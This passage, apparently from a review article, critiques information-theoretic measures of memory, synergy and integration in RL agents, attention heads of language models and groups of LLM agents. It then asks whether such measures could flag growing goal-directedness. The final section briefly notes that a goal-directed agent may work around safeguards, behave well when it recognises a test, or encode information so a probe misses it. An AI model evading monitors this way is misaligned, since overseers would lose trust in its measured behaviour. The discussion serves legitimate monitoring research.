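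A further test replaced the pattern 2, 1, 1 with 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern perfectly when they could see it and went on producing 2, 1, 1 when they could not. The information measures had no interesting relationship with success. This would be expected if all the agents behaved this way, because each would be right on every visible step and a third of the hidden ones, leaving hardly any differences in success for the measures to predict.

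### What A0 counts in a network

By the end of training, A0 made up a small part of the total information I(S′;S,E) for h up to 0.5, and most of it at higher h. Ingel and colleagues conclude that agents with few observations become more autonomous. However, A0 measured in bits fell as h increased, and its share grew only because the total fell faster.

Another problem is that, at least before binning, A0 equals H(S′|E), the variety in the agent's memory that the current state of the world doesn't explain. This is because an LSTM's next state follows exactly from its present state and its input, so S and E together leave no uncertainty about S′.

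Suppose the LSTM tracks only its position in the pattern. The world's state includes the position even when the symbols are hidden, so E determines S′ and A0 = 0. Yet this agent depends entirely on its memory in every hidden round. It scores zero because A0 conditions on the true state of the world, which the agent can't see. Conditioning on the agent's observation instead would give the same values as R, which are well above zero for this agent.

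If the memory also contains a bit that flips at every step and has no effect on the agent's actions, A0 rises from 0 to 1 bit. The several bits that Ingel and colleagues measured must likewise come from something other than the position in the pattern, such as leftover traces of earlier rounds. Shared information therefore better indicates whether the agent has learned the pattern, and A0 and the unique term are poor measures of how much the agent relies on memory.

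In the journal's peer-review record, one reviewer raised similar doubts, warning about histogram estimates of mutual information and asking what the study added to the definitions and why anyone would need another measure of success. Ingel and colleagues replied that such estimates converge when the number of bins is fixed, and described the work as an initial demonstration. However, the estimates converge only as the amount of data grows without limit, which gives little assurance about their accuracy with 600 steps.

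They now present the measures as a way to monitor an agent's strategy, and suggest that in harder tasks the measures might detect learning before the reward rises. That would be useful, but showing it requires an example in which shared information rises while the reward stays flat. In the pattern task, the two rose together.

An older method, *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016), estimates the mutual information between an agent's past behaviour and its current action. It only requires watching the agent, so there is no need to choose how to bin its memory. The estimate gives a lower bound on the memory the agent needs, however its network works. An agent that reproduces the hidden pattern chooses 2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, so its action has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Its past behaviour fully determines that action, so the bound is also 0.92 bits, well below the 1.58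 bits needed to track three positions. The bound also excludes the flipping bit, which never affects an action.

### Synergy and damage in small networks

Proca and colleagues first used supervised learning to train networks on one of two rules. COPY outputs the first of two input bits, while XOR outputs 1 if the bits differ. Each network had two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons, and the researchers trained ten networks for each condition.

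The study treated every pair of neurons in a layer as two sources and the whole next layer as the target. It then averaged over the pairs and divided by the total information, so the results are shares rather than bits. For these networks, it sorted activations between 0 and 5 into three bins and used plug-in estimates. Sampling error is a minor concern because the two input bits allow only four different inputs.

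Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both rules, presumably because a network that can lose any neuron does better if several neurons carry the same information. The article's main text gives p-values instead of effect sizes, but with ten networks in each group, p < 0.001 requires a difference of at least 1.75 standard deviations.

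The researchers then removed neurons from the trained networks one at a time, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, especially in the XOR networks. After training with dropout, the COPY networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, but the XOR networks still failed quickly when they lost their synergistic neurons.

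Proca and colleagues suggest that synergistic neurons may carry more information, may be necessary for combining inputs, or may be more fragile because losing one disrupts the information its partners carry. The experiment may also be partly comparing active neurons with inactive ones, if the least synergistic neurons include ReLU neurons that output zero for every input. Such a neuron has no synergy with anything, and removing it changes nothing. Matching neurons by how much information they carry would help to separate these explanations.

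Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) published an earlier version of the study under the same title. The journal version adds networks with 20 neurons per layer and four other ways of placing the bins, with similar results.

### An agent between two pits

The reinforcement-learning experiment used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world for testing physical common sense. The agent stands on a platform with one pit in front of it and another behind. One pit contains a reward of 4 points, while entering the other deducts 1 point and ends the episode. The agent can't see into either pit, but it can work out where the reward is from the barriers on its left and right. The reward is in front if both barriers are walls or both are cardboard boxes, and behind if they differ, so the agent has to compute XOR. It senses the type and distance of the nearest object in three directions, as well as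 its own position, speed and health.

The policy network again had two layers of ten neurons. After training on this task, some agents moved to a three-barrier version, in which the reward was behind the agent if the number of boxes was odd. Others kept two barriers but had to cross longer platforms of 10, 20 and then 30 units.

The share of synergy rose significantly from the two-barrier task to the three-barrier task (p < 0.01), although the agents never fully mastered three barriers. If the test covers ten agents measured twice, the average rise was at least one standard deviation of the individual changes. Longer platforms produced no significant rise, although the agents learned to cross them. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy grows when an agent has to integrate a new source of information, not merely when it learns another task.

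Their formula, minimum mutual information, allows a simpler explanation. It counted half of the information about the door and the light as synergy, although the two facts were unrelated. The main results treat pairs of sensed directions as the sources and the first layer of neurons as the target. Suppose each barrier is a random bit, and the first layer passes on the left and right bits without combining them and ignores the front one. The left–right pair then also gets a synergy share of one-half. The two pairs that include the front get none, so the average share is one-sixth.

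If the first layer now passes on the front barrier as well, every pair has a share of one-half and the average triples, even though the layer hasn't computed any XOR. The rise would also occur in agents that fail the task, as these did, but not on longer platforms, where there is no new barrier to register. Combining barriers would raise the share too, since a layer that kept only the XOR of two barriers would have a share of 1 for that pair. We therefore can't tell from the increase alone whether the layer is combining barriers or just passing on one more.

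Proca and colleagues repeated their calculations with a second redundancy formula, which averages the smaller contribution over the possible outcomes of the target. In this example, the second formula gives exactly the same values as the first, so agreement between the two is not conclusive. A formula that treats separate facts as unique information would be a better check.

The finding about distance also depends on dividing by the total. *Jack of All Trades, or Master of One* (Proca, 2021), a master's thesis with earlier runs of the experiment, reports synergy in bits. Measured this way, synergy rose in both sequences of tasks, and by the end of the longer-platform sequence it exceeded the level in agents trained only on a long platform. The fixed bin edges could explain part of this if the activations grew during training.

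The interpretation of synergy also changed between the thesis and the journal article. The thesis describes synergy as an inefficient form of storage that networks convert into unique information when they can, while the journal article lists storing more information in the same number of neurons as one of its main advantages. These accounts make different predictions about an agent that has finished learning, so the measurements so far do not seem to establish what synergy is for.

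### Two tasks at once

The last experiments again used supervised training, this time with recurrent networks of ten units. In each task, the network receives two signals over time and has to report which is stronger. The signals arrive through one of two groups of inputs, called modalities. In some tasks, the other modality carries distracting signals that the network must ignore. Proca and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks that used the same modality (congruent) or different ones (incongruent). The networks learned the two tasks either one after the other or mixed together.

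For congruent pairs, the order of training made little difference to accuracy or synergy. For incongruent pairs, networks that learned the tasks one after the other partly forgot the first, and had lower accuracy and synergy than networks with mixed training. With mixed training, incongruent pairs led to more synergy than congruent ones (p < 0.0001). With 40 networks in one group and 20 in the other, this p-value implies a difference of at least 1.1 standard deviations.

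The comparison between training orders is more convincing because the tasks are the same in both groups. Congruent and incongruent pairs give the network different inputs, and the calculation counted inputs as well as hidden units as sources, so some of the gap between the two kinds of pair could exist in any network.

The formula causes the same problem as before. Two units that follow different modalities would look synergistic even if they never interacted, and two that follow the same modality would look redundant. A network that forgets one modality would lose this apparent synergy along with its accuracy.

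The estimator makes that explanation more likely. For these networks, Proca and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, which reshapes each variable into a normal distribution and then applies the Gaussian formula for mutual information. This method still misses relationships that leave no correlation, such as XOR. The synergy in the recurrent networks is therefore of a different kind from that in the logic-gate networks, despite the shared name. The results show that networks able to handle two modalities carry information about both, but they are weaker evidence that individual units combine that information.

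### Would larger agents show the same?

In both studies, the measured information varied with the demands of the task. Shared information rose with success when the agent had to remember, and synergy rose when the agent had to take in more inputs. This resembles the animat results, in which harder memory tasks led to higher Φ. But Proca and colleagues suggest that their networks may have needed synergy partly because they had few neurons and a lot to encode, so, as with the animats, the trend might weaken or vanish in a network with many spare units.

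The method could also miss some synergy. Proca notes in the thesis that, in earlier work on generative networks, synergy was mostly between pairs of neurons in small networks and spread over larger groups as networks grew. An average over pairs might therefore fall with network size even if total synergy increased. Going from 10 to 20 neurons per layer did not change the logic-gate results, but that increase is too small to rule this out.

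Neither study tested whether a measure can predict anything about an agent it wasn't fitted to, such as one with another design or on another task. Ingel and colleagues used one network design in the pattern task, and Proca and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only in variants of a single puzzle. So the correlations can't provide a threshold above which some other agent counts as autonomous or flexible.

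As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated either study on a much larger reinforcement-learning agent. The closest recent work is the MiniHack study by Immertreu and colleagues, which did not calculate autonomy, closure or synergy. Its agents would be a reasonable place to start, because the simulator provides the true position and each room can supply hundreds of thousands of samples. But a researcher would have to replace the joint state of the agents' 512 LSTM units with something much smaller, such as a probe's output, before calculating A0 or A*.

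## What did the measures show in language models and groups of them?

Even a small language model has hundreds of attention heads and vectors of a thousand or more numbers, so researchers have to compress its activity drastically before computing any of these measures. In the most substantial study so far, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each head to one number per token and looked for synergy between pairs of heads. Others have computed Φ-like scores from a model's text or vectors, or treated whole models as the parts of a group.

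### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. The easiest tasks were correcting grammar and doing simple arithmetic, and the hardest were inventing a sport for Mars and writing a scene in which one character comforts another. Each model wrote 100 tokens in reply. At every token, the researchers recorded the L2 norm (length) of each head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded the outputs of experts instead.

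They then applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to every pair of heads. They kept two of its 16 terms: information that is synergistic at one token and still synergistic at the next, and information that is redundant at both. They averaged each head's values over all its partners and all prompts, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

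Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. This pattern appeared in all four model families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek). The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core. They compare the pattern with a similar division in the human brain between regions that combine information and regions that handle sensation and movement. They also tracked Pythia-1B through training and found that the pattern was absent at the earliest checkpoints and emerged gradually.

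A difference in ranks doesn't show the actual amounts of synergy and redundancy. Suppose three heads have synergies of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits and redundancies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 bits. The third head gets the highest score, although its redundancy is more than 20 times its synergy. The average score over all heads is always zero, so every network has some heads that look synergistic. The finding therefore shows only where synergy is relatively high. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two ΦID terms but subtracts the amounts themselves, so a positive score in that paper means more synergy than redundancy.

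The Pythia result is good evidence that the transformer design alone doesn't produce the pattern. But if each checkpoint wrote its own replies, as the method describes, the text changed along with the network. A model at the start of training writes nearly random tokens, so its heads would show little regularity over time whatever their connections. Feeding the same text to every checkpoint would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the network.

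Using the norm also discards most of the information in a head's output, because it keeps the vector's length but not its direction. The output vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a norm of 5, so a head that switched between them to represent two different facts would appear constant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also left out the layers' other main component, the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters.

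The series are also short, since a reply of 100 tokens provides only 99 steps from one token to the next. If the estimates use a Gaussian formula, two pairs of variables that are unrelated to each other would appear to share about 0.03 bits over 99 independent steps. If the norms drift so slowly that 99 steps are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the bias rises to about 0.14 bits. Averaging over 60 prompts makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias. An equal bias in all heads would not affect their ranks, but norms may well drift more slowly in some layers than in others, which would make the bias unequal.

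Measuring only pairs also misses any synergy among larger groups. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) looked at groups of three heads in the early layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. It took the information shared among all three heads and subtracted the sum of what each pair shares. This gives 2 − 3 = −1 for three copies of one random bit, and 1 − 0 = 1 for two independent fair coin flips and their XOR. The result was negative for every group measured, so redundancy outweighed synergy. This fits the redundancy that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found in early layers, but it doesn't test their claim about the middle layers.

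### Which redundancy formula did the study use?

The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's original redundancy formula, which takes the smaller contribution for each outcome of the target and then averages across outcomes. But Riedl and Rosas write that the study used minimum mutual information, which takes the smaller of the two overall contributions. Rosas is also an author of the study, so this account comes from someone who worked on it.

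The software supports Riedl and Rosas. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they used existing ΦID code. Its documentation, Imperial Mind Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists Gaussian estimation and minimum mutual information as the defaults. The formula in the paper's methods section sums over separate outcomes, so using it would require binning the norms, but the paper doesn't describe any bins. Minimum mutual information is therefore the more likely choice, though confirming this would require the researchers' own script.

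Either formula can give nonzero synergy between independent heads. Suppose two independent heads are each weak or strong with equal probability, and each keeps its level from one token to the next. Together they carry 2 bits forward, one in each head, and both bits would be unique in a sensible decomposition.

Minimum mutual information gives a different answer. It counts one of the two bits as redundant, as in the example of the door and the light. But the redundancy about either head's next state taken separately is zero, because only one head predicts it. Solving ΦID's equations with these values gives 2 bits of synergy that persists as synergy. The other non-zero terms, four of +1 bit and four of −1 bit, sum to zero. Williams and Beer's formula gives the same redundancies in this example, and therefore the same result.

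More generally, if two independent heads carry c₁ and c₂ bits of information about their own futures, minimum mutual information gives a persistent synergy of twice the smaller amount. A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic just because the strength of its output changes slowly. The ranking can't show whether the middle layers contain many such heads or really combine information.

One check would be to pair a head's activity in one reply with another head's activity in a reply to a different prompt. The two can't have interacted, so any remaining synergy must come from persistence within each head, patterns common to all replies, or estimation bias. The published results don't include this comparison.

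### Removing and retraining the synergistic heads

The study's interventions test whether highly ranked heads matter, however one interprets the ranking. In the first intervention, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the result with that of using five random orders. They measured the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprise per token from using the damaged model's probabilities in place of the original's. If the original gives two words a probability of one-half each and the damaged model gives them one-quarter and three-quarters, the divergence is 0.5 log₂ 2 + 0.5 log₂ (2/3) ≈ 0.21 bits. They gave both models the text that the original had generated, so early differences couldn't accumulate.

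In all four models, the output changed more when the researchers switched off the synergistic heads first than when they switched off heads in random orders. A larger change in output does not necessarily mean a loss of ability, so they also tested accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy much more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

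These results show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but not that the heads matter because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while randomly selected heads are spread across the network. Damaging many heads in the same few layers could do more harm than damaging as many scattered heads, whatever the heads do. Choosing the comparison heads from the same layers would test this.

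In the second intervention, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning on MATH training problems, updating the most synergistic half led to the highest accuracy. With supervised training on a different set of worked solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three choices.

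The reported advantages, measured as Hedges' g, were about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, with a small correction for sample size. With only five runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 0 to 2.8. The second is clearly not due to chance. However, a large g can mean a small gain in accuracy. If accuracy typically varies between runs by only 0.2 percentage points, a g of 5 is a gain of about one point.

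The researchers also tested each reinforcement-learning run at six checkpoints and kept the best score. This raises all three averages, so it doesn't obviously favour one group, but it makes the runs look more alike. The highest of six independent, equally noisy scores varies only about 65% as much as a single score. If such noise caused all the spread between runs, using a fixed checkpoint would have reduced the two values of g to about 0.9 and 3.2. The advantage over random heads might then disappear, though the advantage over redundant heads would remain.

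Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy helps with generalisation, which reinforcement learning encourages, and not with memorisation, which they associate with supervised training. The experiment doesn't isolate this difference, because the two kinds of training also used different data. The reinforcement-learning test used new problems from the same collection as the training problems, so it was a fairly easy test of generalisation. The experiment also covers only one model, and training its synergistic half probably meant training mostly the middle layers.

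### Φ computed from vectors and from text

Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, used PyPhi, the standard software for computing exact Φ, on four language models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models only read people's answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend. One question was where someone would look for orange juice that another person had moved.

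Li combined the vectors for each answer with those for the question, joined answers that had received the same score, and added AI-generated variants where necessary. Li then reduced each token's vector to four numbers and set each number to 1 if it was above its average and 0 otherwise. This produced a network of four binary nodes in which each token was one time step. Li reasoned that if Φ reflected something like conscious understanding, better answers should produce higher values. Neither of the two recent versions of Φ reliably separated good answers from poor ones.

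This negative result is weak evidence about language models. Four bits retain very little of a vector with thousands of numbers, and PyPhi treats the sequence of tokens as though each state caused the next, even though a new token from the human answer arrives at each step. The study also compares the quality of human answers rather than different states of the model. Li states that the four-node network is hypothetical and that an isolated value of Φ has no meaning.

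Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, trained a model to raise such a score. They imagine a future superintelligence that meets its designers' objective while also pursuing its own, which they suppose could be a higher Φ. Since a transformer has no internal feedback, they treat the text as the system's state. They call any resulting complexity "superficial" because the state must leave the network and return as input, and because the network is separable from the program that picks its tokens.

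Their Φ is the whole-minus-sum value, here the information that the past text carries about the next token minus the information that each of two parts carries about its own future. They trained GPT-2 Medium for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the sum of Φ and perplexity as the objective. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, equal to 2 raised to the power of its loss in bits. Φ and perplexity were strongly correlated across batches, which they take as evidence that a model could pursue both objectives at once.

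The correlation is largely built into the score. The information that past text carries about the next token equals the token's entropy minus the model's loss, so the first term of the score rises automatically as the loss falls. Miyanishi and Mitani's derivation assumes that the score is large and positive, so that the parts can be neglected, but the measured values were negative. Miyanishi and Mitani suggest that GPT-2 may be too limited to reach a positive value. A simpler explanation is redundancy between the parts, which can make a whole-minus-sum score negative. They also searched for the cut with the lowest value without adjusting for the size of the parts, which can only lower the score.

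The paper gives no results for a model trained on perplexity alone and does not examine the text that the trained model writes. It shows that a training objective can include a Φ-like score, but not that including one changes a model's behaviour.

### A reward for "intrinsic information"

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, did look at what happens to the output. They reduced each token's vector to a few bits, as Li had done, and counted how often each state followed each other state. For a transition that occurs with probability p, the forward-looking half of their score is

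p × log₂(p / average p),

where "average p" is the probability of reaching the same next state from a randomly chosen starting state. The other half applies a similar calculation backwards. With 16 states, a state that always leads to one particular next state scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits if the average is 1/16. A state that leads to every other equally often scores zero. They call this quantity intrinsic information, after one step in the calculation of Φ, but it involves no cuts and therefore doesn't measure integration.

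They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on mathematics problems, adding this score to a reward for correct answers. The table compares the resulting model with the original and two others, one trained only for accuracy and one trained to make its outputs more predictable. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems like those in training, Countdown is a number puzzle, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

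| Model | MATH-500: tokens, accuracy | Countdown: tokens, accuracy | GPQA-Diamond: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,831, 89% | 1,189, 30% | 5,753, 17% |
| Accuracy reward only | 2,930, 90% | 2,283, 37% | 5,172, 40% |
| Predictability reward | 2,889, 92% | 3,123, 43% | 6,142, 38% |
| Accuracy and intrinsic information, 4 bits per token | 2,248, 89% | 1,078, 35% | 3,988, 23% |
| Accuracy and intrinsic information, 5 bits per token | 2,059, 89% | 1,068, 30% | 4,846, 23% |

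Akbari and colleagues emphasise that responses became up to 31% shorter while accuracy stayed close to the original model's. Comparing against the model trained only for accuracy is fairer, because it shows what the new reward adds. In that comparison, the new reward reduced token use on mathematics by 23% with 4 bits per token and by 30% with 5, and accuracy fell by one percentage point in both cases. On the science questions, accuracy was 17 points lower. Scores of 17% and 23% on these questions are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and many responses probably ended without a readable answer.

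The outputs also became more predictable, which makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of five answers to each Countdown puzzle raised the original model's accuracy from 30% to 58%. Neither model trained on intrinsic information got above 39% this way.

Akbari and colleagues suggest that responses become shorter because each token has a stronger causal link with its neighbours. Their preliminary experiments, on a smaller model and school-level word problems, point to estimation bias as another possible cause, because the reward shortened responses more when they counted transitions over fewer tokens. When they counted each response separately, responses became about 60% shorter and accuracy fell by nine percentage points. When they pooled all responses to one prompt, responses became just over 30% shorter. When they pooled a whole training batch, responses were 5% longer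 than with the accuracy reward alone.

We would expect this pattern if short texts look more orderly than they are. Suppose there are 32 random states. In a text of 64 tokens, each state occurs about twice, usually with a different successor each time. Each observed transition then has a measured probability of one-half, and the forward-looking score is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 × 32) = 2 bits per token, or 128 bits in total. In a text of 256 tokens where each state occurs eight times with eight different successors, the score is 0.25 bits per token, or 64 bits in total. The true score is zero in both cases, so a model could raise its reward just by writing less. The main experiment used much longer responses, so this bias should have been weaker there and may not explain the whole reduction.

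They also tried rewarding Φ itself. Calculating Φ required so much computation that they were limited to three bits per token. Responses shortened less than with the accuracy reward alone.

Using a score as a reward does little to show that it measures anything useful. In the block game, rewarding R helped evolution produce better animats, which suggests that R captured something the task required. Rewarding intrinsic information made text shorter and more predictable but mostly less accurate than the accuracy reward alone did. After a model has been trained to raise a score, a high value is also weaker evidence of the property the score was meant to indicate, because training may have raised the score in some other way. Akbari and colleagues say that these features do not imply that the model is conscious.

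### Ten agents guessing a number

A group of language models avoids some of these problems, because each model can count as one part and its visible actions as that part's state. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten agents a guessing game. Each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents were not shown one another's guesses or told the size of the group. After each round, they were told only whether the total was too high or too low.

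The game is difficult because agents that all follow the same strategy can't solve it unless the target is a multiple of ten. If the target is 87, ten guesses of 9 are too high and ten guesses of 8 are too low. The group needs a mix such as seven 9s and three 8s, so the agents have to behave differently without communicating.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended narrowing the range by half each time. The second also gave every agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer from Serbia. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

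Three tests looked for structure in the guesses, each measured relative to an equal share of the target:

- **Pairs:** the synergy that two agents' current guesses carry about both of their next guesses, taking the median over all 45 pairs.
- **The whole group:** the information that the group's current error carries about its next error, minus the sum of what each agent's guess carries about it. This is the quantity Ψ that Riedl and Rosas recommend.
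- **Triplets:** the information that three agents carry together about the group's next error, and how much of it the best pair among them lacks.

The games are short, so bias is a serious concern. Riedl split the guesses into two bins, smoothed the frequencies by adding half a count to every combination, and removed trends over time. To correct the remaining bias, he shuffled blocks of rounds 200 times, recomputed each measure and subtracted the median of the shuffled values. For the whole-group test, the correction may be larger than the effect. In a game of 20 rounds, each plug-in information value is about 0.04 bits too high. The test subtracts ten such values from one, so its result is about 0.34 bits too low before correction, while the corrected median over all groups was 0.07 bits.

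That median was significantly above zero for each prompt, though only barely for the third (p = 0.02). But only 3.5% of individual groups reached p < 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl combined the groups' p-values with Fisher's method and got an extremely significant result. This can happen if many groups have slightly low p-values, or if a few have extremely small ones.

The pair test found more, with 32% of groups significant on their own. The share was 37% for the plain prompt, 44% for personas and 18% for the prompt about other agents. In a check with three bins, the first two prompts showed significant synergy after Riedl removed straight-line trends, but the third did not (p = 0.99). When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only halve the range, only the third did (p = 0.025). Riedl regards the second method as the stricter test, but the evidence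 for synergy under any one prompt is fragile because the result depends on the correction.

The triplet test showed the clearest difference. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only with the third prompt, and they predicted it no better than the best pair did. Riedl concludes that thinking about the others made the agents' behaviour more aligned, not that it created complex interactions among three or more of them. In a separate statistical test that didn't need bins, agents differed from one another more consistently with personas, and most consistently with the third prompt.

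Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy helped groups to win. Successful groups stop playing early and leave less data, which could make synergy look harmful. So he measured both only over the first ten rounds, and reweighted the data to compensate for the 23% of groups that had already finished. Neither predicted success by itself, but their product did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). If both are in units of standard deviation, a group one unit above average in each has 27% higher odds of success than the separate effects would predict, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 56%.

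Riedl interprets the result to mean that groups need redundancy to agree on a goal and synergy to divide the work, which is plausible for a game that penalizes identical guesses. However, the product is also positive when both values are below average, so the same coefficient predicts extra success for groups that are low in both. The data would support the interpretation better if groups high in both, considered separately, won most often.

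The evidence that the third prompt improves performance by raising synergy is also thin. The estimated effect was 3.4 percentage points, with p = 0.053, and success rates did not differ significantly between prompts in the first place. In other models, tested with 100 groups per prompt, the third prompt did worse than personas alone in three cases out of four:

| Model | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
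|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Groups of the smallest model mostly failed, yet the combined p-values of the pair test were highly significant for them too, so synergy between pairs does not guarantee competence. The Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about feedback that seemed contradictory because the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to instruct them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

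The accounts of the redundancy formula differ here too. Riedl used Williams and Beer's formula for the main tests, and minimum mutual information for a robustness check and the analysis of success. Riedl and Rosas later say that the main tests also used minimum mutual information. Their summary is imprecise about an experiment that Riedl ran, so it can't by itself settle which formula the study of attention heads used.

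### Long tasks with tools

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of R, predictive information or any substitute for Φ in a single language-model agent doing a long task with tools. The examples that Riedl and Rosas collected in October 2026 are attention heads, groups of agents, and people working with an AI system. The closest data come from the study of attention heads, in which the model wrote 100-token replies without tools or an outside world it could change.

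A long task would provide many more tokens but not necessarily more independent observations, because an agent may spend thousands of tokens on one file or one mistake. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' method could be applied unchanged to a recording of such a task, but the results would be hard to interpret. A head whose output stays strong during one stage of the work and weak during the next would look synergistic when paired with any unrelated head that also changes slowly.

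## Could these measures warn that an agent is becoming goal-directed?

A system is goal-directed to the degree that the pursuit of some objective explains its behaviour. Developers have reason to watch for this during training, because an agent that persistently pursues an objective may work around safeguards in its way. Nobody seems to have tested whether R, predictive information or Φ rises with goal-directedness in trained networks of equal skill. We can still say what a useful warning would need, and try the measures on systems simple enough to calculate by hand.

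### What a warning signal has to do

A warning signal has to rise when an agent becomes more goal-directed, not just when it becomes more capable. Training usually increases both, so almost anything that grows during training will correlate with goal-directedness.

The measure also has to stay low in systems without goals, because even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 has become markedly more goal-directed, and an alarm goes off for 90% of those checkpoints and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 checkpoints, there would be 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms would be correct.

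A warning threshold set on one model should also be meaningful for others. Thresholds on the animat measures transfer poorly, because binned values depend on the scale of the activations and Φ can grow enormously with the number of units. At best, a threshold might hold across checkpoints of a single network, and even then the estimation bias can change during training.

The measure also has to be practical to compute at every checkpoint. Conditional probing probably is, and so are pairwise substitutes for Φ if there are only a few hundred units, but exact Φ requires too much computation.

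Finally, the measure has to remain reliable when it influences training. If developers discard or penalise checkpoints that trigger a warning, they select for low scores, and a model can score low without being any less goal-directed. For example, it could encode its target's location in a combination of two activations that a linear probe can't decode. The opposite problem arises when developers reward high scores, as with the reward for intrinsic information that may have favoured short texts.

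### The case for the measures

The animat measures are attractive mainly because they don't require a guess about the agent's goal. A behavioural test compares an agent's actions with those that would serve a particular goal, so a researcher has to propose the goal first. The most worrying goals may be ones that nobody thought to propose. R still requires a choice of facts about the world, but predictive information and Φ need only a recording of the agent or a description of its network.

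The measures also use the agent's internal state. An agent that recognises a test might behave well throughout it, while its memory still tracks something that the test gave it no reason to track. For the same reason, the measures might change before behaviour does. For example, an agent could learn to track who is supervising it some time before it learns to use that information. This is plausible, but in the pattern task, the closest test so far, shared information and success rose together.

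*General agents contain world models* (2025) also provides some theoretical support. It considers agents that take a goal as part of their input and have a limited failure rate on all goals up to a certain complexity. In the proof, such an agent chooses between two goals concerning an uncertain event, such as a door opening when pushed. One goal is for the event to happen at most k times in n attempts, and the other is for it to happen more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so an observer can work out the probability of the event by varying k and watching which goal the agent picks.

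Suppose the door opens 70% of the time and the agent gets ten attempts. "More than six" has a probability of 65%, so the agent should choose it over "at most six". But "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, so the agent should choose it over "more than seven". An observer who sees only the agent's choices can infer from the switch between k = 6 and k = 7 that the door opens roughly two times in three.

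An agent that can achieve many different goals must contain knowledge of how its world responds to actions. But finding this knowledge in a system does not show that the system is becoming goal-directed, because it can have the knowledge without pursuing anything. R also leaves out knowledge stored in fixed weights, and no measure of shared information can detect a goal that never changes.

### Four systems with known answers

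Four toy systems show how the measures behave when it is clear whether there is a goal.

A weather program has no goal, and nothing it prints affects the weather. Each morning a barometer shows one of four equally likely readings, and the reading determines the next day's weather. The display goes blank at noon, but the program keeps the reading in two self-copying bits until it prints a forecast in the evening. At noon, the blank display leaves two bits of uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, which the memory removes, so R = 2 bits. The memory at noon also determines the memory in the evening, so A*, the information an agent's present state carries about its next one, is 2 bits.

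The goal-directed counterpart is a mouse from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. It can tell where the cheese is and always walks towards it. If E is the position of the cheese, the sensors leave no uncertainty about E, so R = 0. If the mouse has no memory and someone places new cheese at random after each trial, its state in one trial gives no information about its state in the next, so A* = 0 too.

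A clock is another system without a goal. Suppose an agent's memory consists of two bits that cycle through 00, 01, 10 and 11, whatever happens outside. The count is unrelated to the world, so R = 0. Each state determines the next, so A* = 2 bits.

The last system is a planner that receives a map of three junctions, each with an open door on the left or the right, so there are eight equally likely maps. In a single feedforward pass, it computes the three turns that lead to the exit. Its input contains the whole map and it retains nothing from previous maps, so R = 0 and A* = 0. Its Φ is also zero, as it is for any feedforward network.

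| System | Goal? | R | A* | Exact Φ | Sensor-to-motor information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather program | No | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse that sees the cheese | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
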